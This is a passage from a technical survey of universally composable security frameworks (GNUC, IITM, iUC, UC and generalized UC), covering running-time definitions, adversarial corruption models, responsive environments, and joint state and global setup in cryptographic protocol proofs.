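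GNUC handles the remaining cases with *invitations*. A protocol machine may invite the adversary to send it one particular message, and the adversary may invite the environment in the same way. An invited message does not count towards the flow limit, but it does not add to anyone's allowance of running time either, so the designer has to make sure that answering it takes little computation. The framework deletes each invitation once the invited message has been sent. GNUC needs invitations mainly for corruption and for protocols that share keys. A deployed protocol can omit them, because they carry no information that its machines use, but a protocol without them may no longer be suitable as a building block.

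Signatures and public-key encryption still cause trouble. In UC05's ideal signature functionality, the simulator supplies the signing algorithm at the start. A real signature scheme already contains its algorithm, so the real protocol and the adversary exchange no corresponding message. The simulator therefore has to send the functionality a program without any message from the environment to justify it, which breaks the flow limit. The encryption functionality has the same problem. Hofheinz and Shoup suggest three ways around it:

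1. Designers can avoid these functionalities and use the standard security definitions of signatures and encryption directly. Hofheinz and Shoup think this is usually no harder.
2. They can write the algorithm into the functionality, which gives a separate functionality for each signature scheme.
3. They can change the real protocol so that it first requests a sufficiently long string from the adversary. The environment then has to supply that string, and the simulator gains enough flow to send the algorithm.

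The third option amounts to padding. Hofheinz and Shoup say this is the only case in their experience where a real protocol would need such an artificial change. The first two options also fix a separate fault in the functionalities. If the simulator can supply any program, it can supply one that runs for too long, and then the functionality is not efficient under any reasonable definition.

GNUC lets designers replace a component without analysing the running time of the whole protocol again, but whoever writes the ideal functionalities has to anticipate what simulators will need to send. That seems a reasonable division of labour for channels and commitments, which many protocols reuse. It is less attractive for someone who wants to use a published functionality written without flow limits in mind.

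### IITM: bounded in almost every run

Küsters named his machines "inexhaustible" because they never lose the ability to respond. A machine can reject a message in CheckAddress mode without using up running time that it will need later.

According to Hofheinz and Shoup, the original IITM definition of polynomial time was close to UC05's and needed similar padding. *The IITM Model*, the later account of the framework, uses a more general notion based on the one by Hofheinz, Unruh and Müller-Quade, and its stated aim is to express all reasonable protocols without artificial padding or extra messages. It has one condition for environments and another for protocols:

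An environment is *universally bounded* if a single polynomial in k and the length of its external input limits its running time, whatever system it is connected to. A protocol is *environmentally bounded* if, for every such environment, some polynomial in k and the length of the external input limits the protocol's running time in all but a negligible fraction of runs.

Both limits apply to the work in Compute mode. A protocol may have a different polynomial for each environment, whereas GNUC requires one polynomial for all environments. Alice and Bob can again send their long message without padding. Signature functionalities are easier to handle than in GNUC because the simulator can send the algorithm without waiting for a message of similar length from the environment.

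The words "except in a negligible fraction of runs" look like a technicality, and it would seem cleaner to require the limit in every run. *The IITM Model* considers such a strict version and rejects it, because composition fails. Two subroutines that differ only with probability 2⁻ᵏ are enough to show why:

1. The *quiet* subroutine accepts every message and never answers.
2. The *erratic* subroutine draws k random bits when it starts. If they are all zero, it sends every message back to its caller for the rest of the run. Otherwise, it behaves like the quiet one.
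3. Both are strictly bounded on their own, since they do a fixed amount of work for each message. Each also realizes the other, because an environment can notice a difference only with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is negligible.
4. Now let the returner from the earlier example call one of them. With the quiet subroutine, the first message disappears and control passes back to the environment. With the erratic subroutine, the message circles between the two machines forever with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

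No polynomial limits the running time of the second combination in every run, so the strict definition does not count it as an efficient protocol. Yet one subroutine realizes the other, so a composition theorem should allow the exchange. The strict time limit applies even to runs that occur with negligible probability, which do not affect indistinguishability. If the running-time condition excludes such runs, both combinations are acceptable. Two other basic results also fail under the strict definition: "realizes" is no longer transitive, and a simulator for the dummy adversary is no longer enough to prove that one protocol realizes another.

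The exception for negligible events does not help with the relay and the echo, because the message circles forever in every run. The relay and the echo are both environmentally bounded, and so is the returner with the relay, but the returner with the echo is not. A designer using the IITM model, or iUC, which builds on it, therefore has to check the combined protocol's running time. This is easy for most protocols. For example, a key exchange that sends three messages and stops cannot get into a loop with its signature scheme. The check requires more care when two components can keep answering each other.

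### Environments with outside help

Whether the environment receives external input is a separate choice from its time limit. In both the IITM definition and UC05, the environment receives an arbitrary string before the run. This string can differ for each value of k and need not be efficiently computable. Complexity theorists call computation with such advice *non-uniform*. GNUC's environments receive only k, so its model is *uniform*.

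A hash function without a key illustrates the difference between uniform and non-uniform environments. Since it maps long strings to short ones, two different strings must have the same hash value, but finding such a pair may be infeasible. A non-uniform environment can receive a pair as its advice, while a uniform environment has to find one itself.

Proofs in UC05 therefore typically need stronger assumptions, for instance that factoring is hard even for algorithms with advice, but they cover a wider class of environments. Hofheinz and Shoup chose the uniform model for GNUC mainly because it is simpler. They doubt that advice captures any real attack that the uniform model misses, and they expect that GNUC could be made non-uniform without much trouble. They call the matter more of a philosophical debate, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it, since it concerns advice strings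 that exist but that nobody can find.

External input also affects whether it matters if the simulator or the environment is chosen first. In default reactive simulatability, unlike in UC, the simulator is chosen after the environment. If the environment's time limit is a fixed polynomial in k, a simulator chosen afterwards can always have a larger one. Cryptographers have shown that the two definitions differ by using protocols based on time-lock puzzles, which take a chosen number of steps to solve. A simulator chosen after the environment can solve a puzzle that is just too hard for that environment, but one chosen first cannot do so for every environment, because some will have more time than it does.

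In the IITM model, the environment's time limit grows with the length of its external input. The simulator may depend on the environment's program but not on the input's length, so it is no longer guaranteed more time than the environment. *The IITM Model* shows that the two definitions are equivalent with such inputs. They are still not equivalent if the input is only advice that does not change the environment's running time.

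### A budget attached to messages in UC

In the 2018 and 2020 versions of UC, machines still get their running time from other machines, but it is no longer measured by input length. Instead, each message carries a number called its *import*, which machines can pass on but cannot create. A machine may take at most p(n) steps, where n is the import it has received minus the import it has sent.

Unlike in UC05, the import a message carries doesn't depend on its length, so nobody has to send a meaningless string to give a machine more time. Writing 1,000,000 in binary instead of decimal no longer changes how long a machine may run. The designer still has to make sure that Bob receives enough import to read Alice's 10,000-bit message. An ideal functionality must also be able to accept as much import as its implementations need.

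The budget also ends the loop between the returner and the echo. Both machines use some steps in each exchange, and sending import back and forth does not increase the total, so they eventually have to stop. Any combination of machines that satisfy the rule is therefore efficient. However, a machine can again run out of time if the adversary sends it many messages without import. IITM's inexhaustible machines avoid this problem.

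A simulator could also have too little running time if the environment gave the protocol a large budget and the adversary almost none. UC therefore considers only *balanced* environments, which give the adversary at least as much import as they give the protocol.

In the following table, a notion is closed under composition if replacing an efficient component with an efficient protocol that realizes it always leaves the larger protocol efficient.

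| Notion | What limits running time | Padding | Closed under composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed polynomial per machine (UC 2001, reactive simulatability) | The security parameter | None, but designers must limit the number and length of messages | Yes |
| UC05 | Input received minus input passed to subroutines | Needed often | Yes |
| Reactive polynomial time | The whole run with any efficient environment | None | No |
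| GNUC | Total length of the environment's messages, with a flow limit on adversaries | Rarely needed; one option for signatures and encryption | Yes |
| IITM, environmentally bounded | The whole run, except with negligible probability | None | No |
| UC 2018 and 2020 | Import received minus import sent | Numbers replace meaningless strings, but designers must still distribute them | Yes |

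## Corruption and interruptions by the adversary

The meaning of a proof that a protocol tolerates two corrupted parties depends on how the framework defines corruption. An adversary who corrupts a machine typically learns its state and controls it from then on. The frameworks differ on who may order a corruption, whether it spreads to other machines, and how the ideal system reproduces it. They must also limit how the adversary can affect uncorrupted machines, because ideal functionalities often request a value from her mid-calculation, and she can use the pause to interfere.

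The simulator must be able to corrupt parties in the ideal system, since it could not otherwise reproduce what an adversary learns by corrupting them in the real one. But it must not be allowed to corrupt parties that are honest in the real system. Suppose all the bidders in an auction are honest. A simulator that corrupted them all in the ideal system would receive their bids, run the real protocol internally, and return its results as the bidders' outputs. The environment could not distinguish the two systems, however insecure the protocol was, so every protocol would realize every functionality that accepts the same inputs.

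Each framework therefore ties corruptions in the ideal system to those in the real one. In UC05, the environment must authorize each corruption, and in GNUC, the environment starts each one. In the IITM model and iUC, the environment can query a machine's corruption status, so it can detect a simulator that corrupts too many parties.

### Taking over a party through its channels

Hofheinz and Shoup propose as a general principle that a machine counts as corrupted if any of its subroutines is corrupted. They argue that a protocol is only as good as the protocols it relies on, and that published security proofs assume this principle even when it is unstated.

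The main example is secure function evaluation, in which several parties compute a function of their private inputs without revealing anything except the result. Suppose five parties want the sum of their inputs modulo a large prime p. Each party splits its input into five shares, one per party, such that any three shares determine the input and any two reveal nothing about it. The parties exchange the shares over ideal secure channels, and each party has a main machine and a separate subroutine for its channels. Each party then adds the shares it holds and announces the sum, and any three of these sums determine the total. The designer wants the protocol to keep inputs private if at most two parties are corrupted.

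The adversary corrupts the channel subroutines of Carol, Dave and Erin, but none of the five main machines. The adversary then receives three of Alice's shares and three of Bob's, enough to compute both inputs. She can also send shares in the names of the other three, so she can choose their inputs to produce any total she wants. If a party counts as corrupted only when its main machine is corrupted, nobody is corrupted here, and the designer's theorem should apply.

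Earlier versions of UC allowed the adversary to corrupt only whole parties, but UC05 let it corrupt a subroutine and leave the caller honest. The environment had to authorize the corruption of each machine by naming that exact machine. In the example, the environment names three channel machines, which do not exist in the ideal system. The ideal system has only the summation functionality and five relays, and the environment has not authorized the corruption of any of them.

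The simulator must still show the environment three of Alice's shares. It knows at most the total, so if the environment chose the inputs at random, the simulator's shares match Alice's input with probability 1/p, while the real shares always match. The protocol therefore does not realize the summation functionality in UC05, even though the attack amounts to corrupting three parties and the designer never claimed security against that.

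Hofheinz and Shoup point out that UC05 has no rule letting the simulator corrupt Carol's relay whenever the environment authorizes the corruption of any machine with Carol's party identifier. Such a rule seems natural, but they find it unclear how to define it. Some authors used the notion anyway, including Canetti and his co-authors in their 2007 paper on generalized UC.

### Look-alike machines

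In UC05, the adversary could also take over Carol's channels without corrupting anything, because it could create machines and choose their programs and identities. Before Carol's main machine opened a channel, the adversary could create a machine with the identity that Carol's end of the channel would have. The ideal channel distinguished its users only by identity and had no access to their programs, so it treated the adversary's machine as Carol's.

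When Carol's main machine later tries to use the channel, it finds the wrong program under that identity and receives an error signal. Carol then knows something is wrong, but Alice and Bob do not, and they continue to send Carol's shares to the adversary. If the adversary does the same to Dave and Erin, she learns as much as before. This time the environment has authorized no corruptions, so the simulation again fails.

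A designer could make this attack harder by adding safeguards to the protocol, but Hofheinz and Shoup know of few, if any, published protocols that have them. Telling the ideal channel which program contacts it would not be enough either, because the trick also works at another layer, as it did with the flipper's helper. The adversary could place her impostor above a genuine channel subroutine, and the recipient would then need to know the sender's whole chain of callers to detect it.

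In GNUC, a machine's path-name identity already contains this information, and the adversary can create protocol machines only as subroutines of machines it has corrupted. UC's 2018 rule that the adversary can write only to existing machines also prevents it from creating machines directly.

### Corruption from the top down

GNUC enforces the trust principle by making every corruption start at the top of the tree of calls:

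1. The environment sends a special "corrupt" message to a machine it calls directly, such as Carol's main machine.
2. Carol's machine sends its state to the adversary and stops following its program.
3. From then on, it forwards every message it receives to the adversary. She can instruct it to pass the "corrupt" message to a subroutine, or to send any message to its ideal machine.
4. A corrupted subroutine behaves in the same way, so the adversary can work her way down to Carol's channels.

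A machine accepts the "corrupt" message only from its caller. To attack the summation protocol through its channels, the environment must therefore first corrupt the main machines of Carol, Dave and Erin. Three parties are then openly corrupted, so a theorem about two corrupted parties does not apply.

The counterparts of these main machines in the ideal system are the relays with the same identities. When the environment corrupts Carol's relay, the simulator can use it to send inputs to the summation functionality in her name. A relay keeps no record of the messages it has passed on, so its state contains nothing useful. Instead, the functionality's program defines what to disclose, such as Carol's input, once the functionality is notified of the corruption.

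The adversary can also create new subroutines of a corrupted machine, for example to open a channel to Alice that Carol never opened. Hofheinz and Shoup consider this ability essential in any reasonable model of corruption. The new subroutine must run a program that the corrupted machine has declared. This restriction does not weaken the adversary, even though real attackers can run any software they like. A machine with an undeclared program could never connect to an honest one, so the adversary can simply run that program herself.

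GNUC models corruption as ordinary messages between machines. The composition theorem does not depend on what these messages mean, so a designer can adopt different conventions for corruption. In the "honest but curious" model, for example, a corrupted machine reveals its state whenever the adversary requests it but continues to follow its program.

Instructions to corrupt existing subroutines are invited messages, because a simulator might otherwise exceed its flow limit merely by corrupting the machines below a machine that the environment had already corrupted. The extra work is small, because the protocol has already received enough input to create those machines and compute their states.

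### A subroutine with two callers

The top-down rule is simple because every machine in GNUC has one caller. Hofheinz and Shoup use a small puzzle to show what happens when a machine has more than one. A machine M calls N₁ and N₂, which both call the same machine P. The puzzle is whether N₂ is corrupted after the adversary corrupts M, then N₁, then P.

Suppose M is a messaging program, N₁ and N₂ are two key exchanges, and P holds the signing key for both. N₂ still follows its program, but the adversary can now sign anything in its name, so N₂'s partner can no longer verify who is at the other end. N₂ is therefore corrupted under the trust principle. UC05 allowed shared subroutines but had no rule for this case.

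Hofheinz and Shoup recommend that any framework with shared subroutines require the adversary to corrupt all of P's callers before P itself. GNUC achieves the same effect by running N₁ and N₂ inside one container, which the adversary must corrupt as a whole to reach the signing key. Hofheinz and Shoup admit this may seem extreme, but defend it because everything that relied on the key is compromised once the adversary has it.

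This is convincing for future sessions, but less so for past ones. Suppose N₂ completed the ISO key exchange last week, and both sides have since deleted their secret exponents. A thief who steals only the signing key today can impersonate its owner from now on, but she cannot compute last week's session key from the recorded messages. If the framework requires her to corrupt N₂ to get the signing key, she also receives N₂'s state, which may still include the session key. A theorem proved under that rule therefore does not show whether losing the signing key alone endangers earlier sessions.

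### Being corrupted and being under control

In the IITM model, designers specify corruption as part of each protocol, and the composition theorems hold however they specify it. A common choice is to let the adversary send a "corrupt" message directly to any machine, at any level. Callers, including the environment, can then query the machine's corruption status.

A machine may answer "yes" because the adversary controls it or because one of its subroutines has answered "yes". This separates two cases that GNUC's standard rules combine. If the adversary steals the private key that a key-exchange machine uses, the machine reports that it is corrupted because it can no longer guarantee a secret session key, but it still follows its program. Conversely, if the private key is on a smart card, the adversary can control the key-exchange program without learning the key.

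In the puzzle, N₂ can query P's status, find that P is corrupted, and report itself as corrupted without giving its state to the adversary. To cover past sessions, a designer could have N₂ check P when the exchange finishes and ignore any later theft of the signing key. The theorem would then cover session keys that the parties agreed before the theft, provided that the protocol protects them.

The status query also solves the simulator's problem in the summation example. When the adversary corrupts Carol's channel subroutine, Carol's main machine reports that it is corrupted. The simulator can then corrupt Carol in the ideal system without being noticed, because her reported status is the same in both systems. This works only if the designer specifies that Carol's main machine checks its subroutines. Otherwise the machine answers "no", the simulator cannot corrupt her without being noticed,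 and the proof fails for the same reason as in UC05. The IITM model therefore allows a protocol to satisfy the trust principle but, unlike GNUC, does not guarantee it.

In iUC, a designer selects one of five modes, and the framework supplies the rest unless the designer changes it:

| Mode in iUC | When the adversary can corrupt an entity | What she receives by default |
|---|---|---|
| Incorruptible | Never | Nothing |
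| Static | Only when the entity first becomes active | Its state at that time |
| Dynamic with secure erasures | At any time | Its current state |
| Dynamic without secure erasures | At any time | Its full history, including all messages and random choices |
| Custom | As the designer specifies | As the designer specifies |

The incorruptible mode suits setup assumptions, such as a public random string that the adversary should not be able to choose. In the other standard modes, designers can add conditions on when a corruption succeeds, change what it reveals, and restrict the messages the adversary may send through a corrupted entity. For example, they can rule out corruption during a protected setup phase or prevent the adversary from using a corrupted entity to contact unrelated sessions.

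A designer can require the adversary to corrupt all of an entity's subroutines before the entity itself, which reverses GNUC's order. This models an attacker who takes over a whole computer rather than just one program on it. Camenisch and colleagues note that such a protocol is often easier to analyse, but the result is less detailed.

In iUC, an entity is *explicitly* corrupted if the adversary controls it and *implicitly* corrupted if it reports corruption for another reason, such as a corrupted subroutine. By default, entities answer queries about their corruption status immediately, without involving the adversary or changing their own state. Once an entity has reported that it is corrupted, it must answer all later queries the same way.

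### What the adversary learns, and when

The corruption mode can determine whether a protocol realizes a functionality. For example, a secure channel might encrypt a 1,000-bit message m as c = m ⊕ G(s), where G(s) is a pseudorandom keystream generated from a 128-bit key s. The simulator can use a random ciphertext as long as both parties stay honest, and under static corruption it has this information in advance.

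Under dynamic corruption without erasures, the environment can choose a random message m, see the ciphertext c, and then have the adversary corrupt Alice. The ideal channel reveals m to the simulator, which must present a key s with G(s) = m ⊕ c. There are only 2¹²⁸ keys, but m ⊕ c is equally likely to be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. The probability that a suitable key exists is therefore at most 2⁻⁸⁷², so even a simulator with unlimited computing power almost always fails. In the real system, Alice's key always satisfies the equation, so the environment can tell the two systems apart.

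With a one-time pad, the simulator could present m ⊕ c as the key. It cannot do this with a short key. The environment still has no obvious attack, because an adversary who corrupts Alice is allowed to learn her message anyway.

Secure erasures help only if the parties can delete the key in time. Alice can delete it as soon as she has sent the ciphertext, but Bob needs it until the ciphertext arrives. If the adversary corrupts Bob while the ciphertext is in transit, the simulator faces the same impossible task.

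### Requests in the middle of a local step

Only one machine is active at a time in these frameworks, so when an ideal functionality sends the adversary a request, the adversary gains control of the run. It may activate other machines before it answers, or never answer.

Such requests are common because an ideal functionality often needs information that does not belong in its specification. For example, an ideal signature functionality guarantees that nobody can forge Bob's signature but does not define what a signature looks like. A designer can have it request a string from the adversary each time Bob signs a message. In practice, Bob's computer calculates the signature itself, and an attacker on the network has no chance to intervene.

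Suppose Bob's machine issues numbered receipts for payments. It reads a counter, gets a signature on the receipt, and increases the counter when the signature arrives. With the ideal functionality, the following can happen:

1. A payment arrives. Bob's machine reads the number 7 from its counter and requests a signature on receipt 7.
2. The signature functionality asks the adversary for a string.
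3. Instead of answering, the adversary delivers a second payment to Bob's machine.
4. The counter still shows 7, so the machine requests a signature on another receipt with that number.
5. The adversary answers both requests, and Bob has signed two different receipts numbered 7.

This cannot happen in practice if Bob's software finishes each local calculation before handling the next message. But a proof that uses the ideal signature functionality must cover every adversary, including this one. The receipt protocol therefore fails to realize a functionality that guarantees unique numbers, so the designer cannot use the composition theorem to obtain a result about the protocol with real signatures.

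The designer can make Bob's machine queue new payments while it waits for a signature. The machine then needs rules for what to do if the adversary corrupts the signer during the wait or never replies. These rules make the specification longer without protecting against any real attack, but if the designer leaves them out, the machine's behavior in those cases is undefined.

UC05's signature functionality avoids most interruptions by requesting a signing algorithm once, at the start. Even that single request can cause trouble.

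Corruption can cause interruptions. A convenient way to model static corruption is to have each new machine ask the adversary whether to corrupt it. If the adversary can activate other machines before answering, the new machine is neither honest nor corrupted in the meantime, so it cannot correctly answer a query about its corruption status.

### Responsive environments

The designers of iUC and Robert Enderlein introduced *responsive environments* in 2016 to prevent this kind of interference. A protocol may mark certain messages to the adversary as *restricting*. According to Camenisch and colleagues' account of iUC, the adversary and the environment must answer a restricting message before they send the protocol anything else, though they can do their own calculations first.

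If the signature functionality marks its request as restricting, the adversary must supply the requested string before she can deliver the second payment. Bob's machine therefore gets its signature and raises the counter to 8 before that payment arrives, so the next receipt has a new number and the designer does not need a queue.

Each new iUC entity sends the adversary a restricting message asking whether she wants to corrupt it. Other protocols use restricting messages to obtain cryptographic keys from her.

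A rule that limits the environment changes the definition of "realizes", so theorems that rely on that definition need new proofs. For example, the composition proof must now show that the combined environment is also responsive. If the subroutine sends a restricting message, the old environment and the adversary answer it before the surrounding protocol becomes active again, so the combined environment obeys the rule.

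A simulator may need information from the environment to answer a restricting message. Suppose an ideal functionality sends such a message to ask whether Bob is corrupted. If the simulator passes the question on as an ordinary message, the environment can give the protocol a new input before answering, and the simulator will have broken the rule for restricting messages. The simulator must therefore also use a restricting message to ask the environment, such as the one the real protocol would have sent. iUC's definition of security admits only responsive environments and adversaries, and the framework inherits its composition theorems from the IITM model.

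The rule is safe only for messages that exist purely for modelling. If a designer marked the delivery of a network message as restricting, the adversary could no longer delay it, and the proof would rest on an unstated assumption that the network is reliable. Even signing can be a borderline case. If Bob's software sends each receipt to a remote signing server and accepts new payments while it waits, an attacker who slows the connection can cause the duplicate numbers described above. A restricting message would hide that flaw, so the designer must know how the deployed system computes signatures before choosing how to model them.

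## State shared between protocols: joint state and generalized UC

The composition theorem of basic UC replaces each call to an ideal functionality with a separate protocol run that has its own subroutines and fresh randomness. Deployed systems rarely work this way. For example, Bob signs all his key exchanges with one key, and thousands of unrelated programs look up his certificate at the same authority. Taken literally, the theorem would require him to generate a new key pair for every session. Küsters and Tuengerthal (2008) give this as an example of how modular design leads to impractical implementations in *Joint State Theorems for Public-Key Encryption and Digital Signature Functionalities*.

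### One signing key for many sessions

Suppose a payment protocol uses two independent sessions of an ideal signature functionality for Alice. Alice signs "pay Bob 100" in session 1, and the environment submits that signature for verification in session 2. The functionality for session 2 rejects it, because Alice has signed nothing in that session. If her real software uses one key for both sessions, verification succeeds. The environment can then distinguish the real protocol from the ideal one, and a real attacker might get Bob paid twice.

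The composition proof fails at the same point. The proof constructs an environment that runs all sessions but one internally. Those sessions need Alice's signatures, but her key is in the remaining session, where the environment cannot read it.

Before 2003, cryptographers had to analyse all such sessions together as one large system. Canetti and Rabin, in *Universal Composition with Joint State*, then proved a theorem that lets them analyse one session at a time. It requires a protocol that behaves, in a single run, like many independent copies of the shared component. For signatures, they construct it from one ordinary signature scheme with one key:

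1. When session i requests a signature on m, the protocol signs the pair (i, m).
2. When session i asks whether a signature on m is valid, the protocol checks it as a signature on (i, m).

Alice's signature in session 1 is now a signature on (1, "pay Bob 100"), and session 2 accepts only a signature on (2, "pay Bob 100"). The adversary can't reuse the first signature in session 2 and would have to forge a new one. A designer can therefore analyse a single key exchange with its own ideal signature functionality, extend the result to many key exchanges with the ordinary composition theorem, and then replace all the signature functionalities with the single-key protocol. Küsters and Tuengerthal also apply this technique to public-key encryption. The sender encrypts the session identifier along with the message, and the recipient rejects a plaintext that carries the wrong identifier.

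Sharing a *common reference string* is harder. A trusted party draws this string from a fixed distribution and gives it to all participants. To derive many independent strings from one, Canetti and Rabin use a three-message coin toss. One party commits to a random string, the other replies with a second random string, and the first party then reveals hers. The two strings together determine the new one. Canetti and Rabin also prove that in any protocol for this task, each party must send at least one message for every new string, and the message must be essentially as long as the string. Some tasks can avoid this communication, because there are zero-knowledge protocols that safely use one string for many proofs.

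As with the ISO key exchange, the drawback is that the theorem applies to a protocol that signs (i, m), while the deployed protocol may sign only m. For new protocols, Canetti and Rabin suggest an identifier made of both parties' names and a locally unique string from each, which is unique for an honest party even if the other one cheats.

The theorem also assumes that every program that uses the key follows the same rule. If Alice also uses her key in a program that signs any text it receives, an attacker can submit (2, "pay Bob 100") to that program and use the signature in session 2.

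### How an invented reference string destroys deniability

Some services are open to every program on a network, including programs that an attacker wrote after the service started. Canetti, Dodis and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup*, call such a service a *global setup* and argue that basic UC does not model it correctly. Without some setup, no two-party protocol can realize commitment or zero-knowledge proofs in UC, even with authenticated channels.

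In basic UC, the setup belongs to one session of the real protocol and is absent from the ideal system, so the simulator can invent a reference string and present it to the environment as the real one. A simplified zero-knowledge proof shows what this allows. Let the reference string be a group element y, chosen so that nobody knows the number t with gᵗ = y. Alice proves to Bob that she knows either her secret or t, without revealing which. Since nobody knows t, Bob can conclude that she knows her secret.

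The simulator has to produce a convincing proof without Alice's secret. It picks t first, announces gᵗ as the reference string, and uses t to complete the proof. The environment sees a plausible string and a valid proof, so this part of the simulation succeeds.

Suppose that y is published in a standard that everyone uses. Bob stores Alice's proof and shows it to Carol. The proof is evidence that Alice took part, because Bob does not know t for y and so could not have made it himself. With the ideal functionality, Bob would have received only the word "valid", which he could have written himself. Alice has lost *deniability*, the ability to say that someone else could have fabricated any record of the conversation. The security proof in basic UC does not account for this loss because its simulator fabricates records for a string other than y.

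Sharing a string can also make commitments *malleable*, which means that an attacker can turn someone else's commitment into a related one without knowing what it contains. Canetti and colleagues cite a UC commitment protocol that becomes malleable as soon as two sessions use the same string. In a sealed-bid auction, such an attacker might outbid a competitor without seeing the competitor's bid.

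### An environment with direct access to the setup

Generalized UC (GUC) includes the same setup G in both the real and ideal systems and lets the environment use it directly. The simulator can no longer invent the string, because the environment can get the actual string from G and compare the two.

The environment may also start any number of other protocols, including further sessions of the protocol under test, and all of them may use G. The environment can still read or change the network messages of the tested sessions only through the adversary. Otherwise the definition is the same as in basic UC.

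Proofs about so many simultaneous protocols are difficult, so Canetti and colleagues added a simpler version, *externalized UC* (EUC). Its environment may start only one session of the tested protocol but can also use G.

| Definition | Sessions in the test | Who can use the setup |
|---|---|---|
| Basic UC | One | The parties of that session and the adversary |
| UC with joint state | Many, analysed as one protocol | Only sessions designed to share it |
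| EUC | One | The parties, the adversary and the environment |
| GUC | Any number, alongside arbitrary other protocols | All of these and every other protocol |

Canetti and colleagues claim that EUC and GUC are equivalent for any protocol that shares nothing with the outside except G. One direction is immediate, since every EUC environment is also a GUC environment. For the other, suppose a GUC environment can distinguish many sessions of a protocol π from equally many sessions of an ideal protocol φ. Replacing the sessions one at a time, as in the ordinary composition proof, gives a chain of systems, and the environment must be able to distinguish some neighbouring pair. An EUC environment can then run everything internally except the one session that differs, and forward all setup requests to the real G.

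If the equivalence holds, a protocol that shares no state is secure in GUC exactly when it is secure in basic UC, so older proofs about such protocols remain valid. The equivalence would also let a designer who has analysed one session of π in EUC use π in any larger protocol, even one that uses G for other purposes.

### Why a public string is not enough

The stronger definition rules out many protocols that basic UC accepts. A *commitment* is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope: Alice fixes a bit b in the first phase, Bob learns nothing about it, and she can later reveal b but not change it. Canetti and colleagues prove that no two-party protocol that always terminates can realize commitment in GUC if its only setup is a public reference string. The proof turns the simulator into an attacker:

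1. Suppose such a protocol exists. Its simulator S must be able to handle a corrupted Alice. When she finishes the first phase, S has to give the ideal functionality a definite bit, so S must be able to extract b from her messages.
2. S has no trapdoor, because the string comes from G. Everything it knows about the string is public.
3. An adversary in the real system can therefore run S herself. She corrupts Bob, passes honest Alice's messages to S as if they came from a corrupted Alice, and sends Alice whatever S replies. S then outputs b, before Alice has revealed it.
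4. The environment picks b at random and checks the adversary's answer. In the real system the answer is almost always right. In the ideal system, the functionality tells the simulator only that Alice has committed to something, so any answer is right with probability 1/2.

In basic UC, the argument fails at step 2 because S made the string itself and knows a trapdoor that no real attacker has. The proof covers every setup whose information the environment can also obtain, so even a public random oracle is not enough.

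### Registered keys

A setup must therefore give the simulator something that the adversary in step 3 cannot have. Canetti and colleagues adapt an earlier proposal, *key registration with knowledge*. Each party registers one public key for all its protocols, and the registration authority guarantees that the party can obtain the matching secret key. In the model, only corrupted parties ever retrieve their secret keys, and honest parties run the protocol without them.

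S now extracts a bit from a corrupted Alice by using her secret key, which it can retrieve because she is corrupted. The attack fails because the adversary in step 3 has corrupted only Bob, so it cannot retrieve the secret key of Alice, who is honest.

Registered keys can also restore deniability if, in the simplified proof, Alice shows that she knows either her secret or *Bob's* secret key. The proof convinces Bob as long as he has kept his key to himself, but it does not convince Carol, because Bob could have used his key to fabricate it. This is also why the authority has to guarantee that Bob can obtain his secret key. If he could register a public key without a matching secret key, he could show that he was unable to fabricate the proof, and Alice would again be unable to deny it.

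With this setup, the earlier commitment protocol is secure in GUC if the adversary chooses whom to corrupt before the run and corrupts all machines with the same party identifier together. If she can corrupt parties later, she eventually learns every secret key and can use them to open old commitments. Canetti and colleagues avoided this with a new protocol in which the two parties generate a fresh reference string for each commitment. GUC therefore again allows nearly everything that basic UC allowed, because designers can build protocols for almost any other task from commitments.

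Their new protocol also works with a lighter setup, the *augmented common reference string*. The authority publishes one short string and keeps a master secret that lets it derive a personal key for any name. In this protocol, the string is a verification key for signatures, and Bob's personal key is a signature on his name. When Alice opens a commitment to Bob, she proves that either the opened value is correct or she knows the signature on Bob's name. Honest parties never need to get a key from the authority. Even if the master secret leaks, commitments completed before the leak stay secure.

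Authentication remained a problem because the ideal authenticated channel is deniable, whereas a message that Alice has signed under a public certificate is lasting evidence that she signed it. The usual signature-based protocols therefore cannot realize that channel in GUC. In 2016, Canetti, Daniel Shahaf and Margarita Vald weakened the functionality instead of changing the protocols. Their channel still guarantees that a message came from Alice, but lets the simulator obtain her genuine signature on it. This seems the right choice for protocols where nobody promised deniability, since the specification shows that the signature may become public.

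### Gaps in the formal basis of GUC

GUC was built on UC05 and, unlike UC, was not revised later. In *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines* (2020), Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues concluded that GUC's central definition does not work as written. Canetti also co-authored the original GUC paper.

The problem arises because the environment can start any protocol. Suppose the test compares π with φ, and the environment starts an additional machine that runs π under the session identifier of the tested session. The new machine belongs to that session and can communicate with it if the tested protocol is π, but not if it is φ. For many natural protocols, this lets the environment distinguish the two systems, although the difference corresponds to no real attack. Forbidding the environment to start such a machine is not enough, because it can start another protocol that does so on its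 behalf.

Badertscher and colleagues consider the definition of EUC sensible, apart from the inconsistencies it inherits from UC05. But the proof of its composition theorem relies on GUC, and they found gaps in the claimed equivalence between EUC and GUC. An EUC environment cannot always imitate a GUC environment, since it may not send messages in the name of parties in the tested session. The chain of systems also has a gap. With two sessions, the middle system consists of one session of φ and one of π. The proof reaches this system once with φ outside the environment and once with π outside. It works only if G cannot distinguish the two versions, since otherwise G could behave differently in each. Badertscher and colleagues think someone might be able to supply the missing argument, but the 2007 paper leaves out too many details to judge.

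None of this restores deniability to a protocol with a public string or shows that a particular protocol is insecure. Badertscher and colleagues expect most existing EUC proofs to survive once they specify which identities the environment may use. The problem affects the general theorem, much as the flaws in UC itself did.

### Global subroutines in plain UC

Their repair drops the special framework. In a fixed network, protocols can share a subroutine without difficulty. Suppose that π together with a shared protocol γ realizes φ together with γ, and that a larger protocol ρ contains φ and γ and also uses γ directly. Replacing "φ and γ" with "π and γ" in ρ leaves γ unchanged, so the ordinary composition theorem covers the replacement.

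Full UC does not treat "π and γ" as a protocol, because the two parts have different programs and session identifiers, and γ accepts calls from outside. Badertscher and colleagues therefore put one session of π and any number of sessions of γ inside a wrapper, written M[π, γ]. The wrapper passes messages in and out without affecting what π and γ do, but the framework treats it as a single protocol with no shared parts. They define "π realizes φ in the presence of γ" to mean that M[π, γ] realizes M[φ, γ] in plain UC. To prove their theorem, they insert a wrapper around one session of φ, replace φ with π using the existing UC theorem, remove the wrapper, and repeat this for the next session.

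The theorem has several conditions:

- Apart from γ, sessions of π and φ may not share subroutines with anything outside them, and γ's own subroutines must be private.
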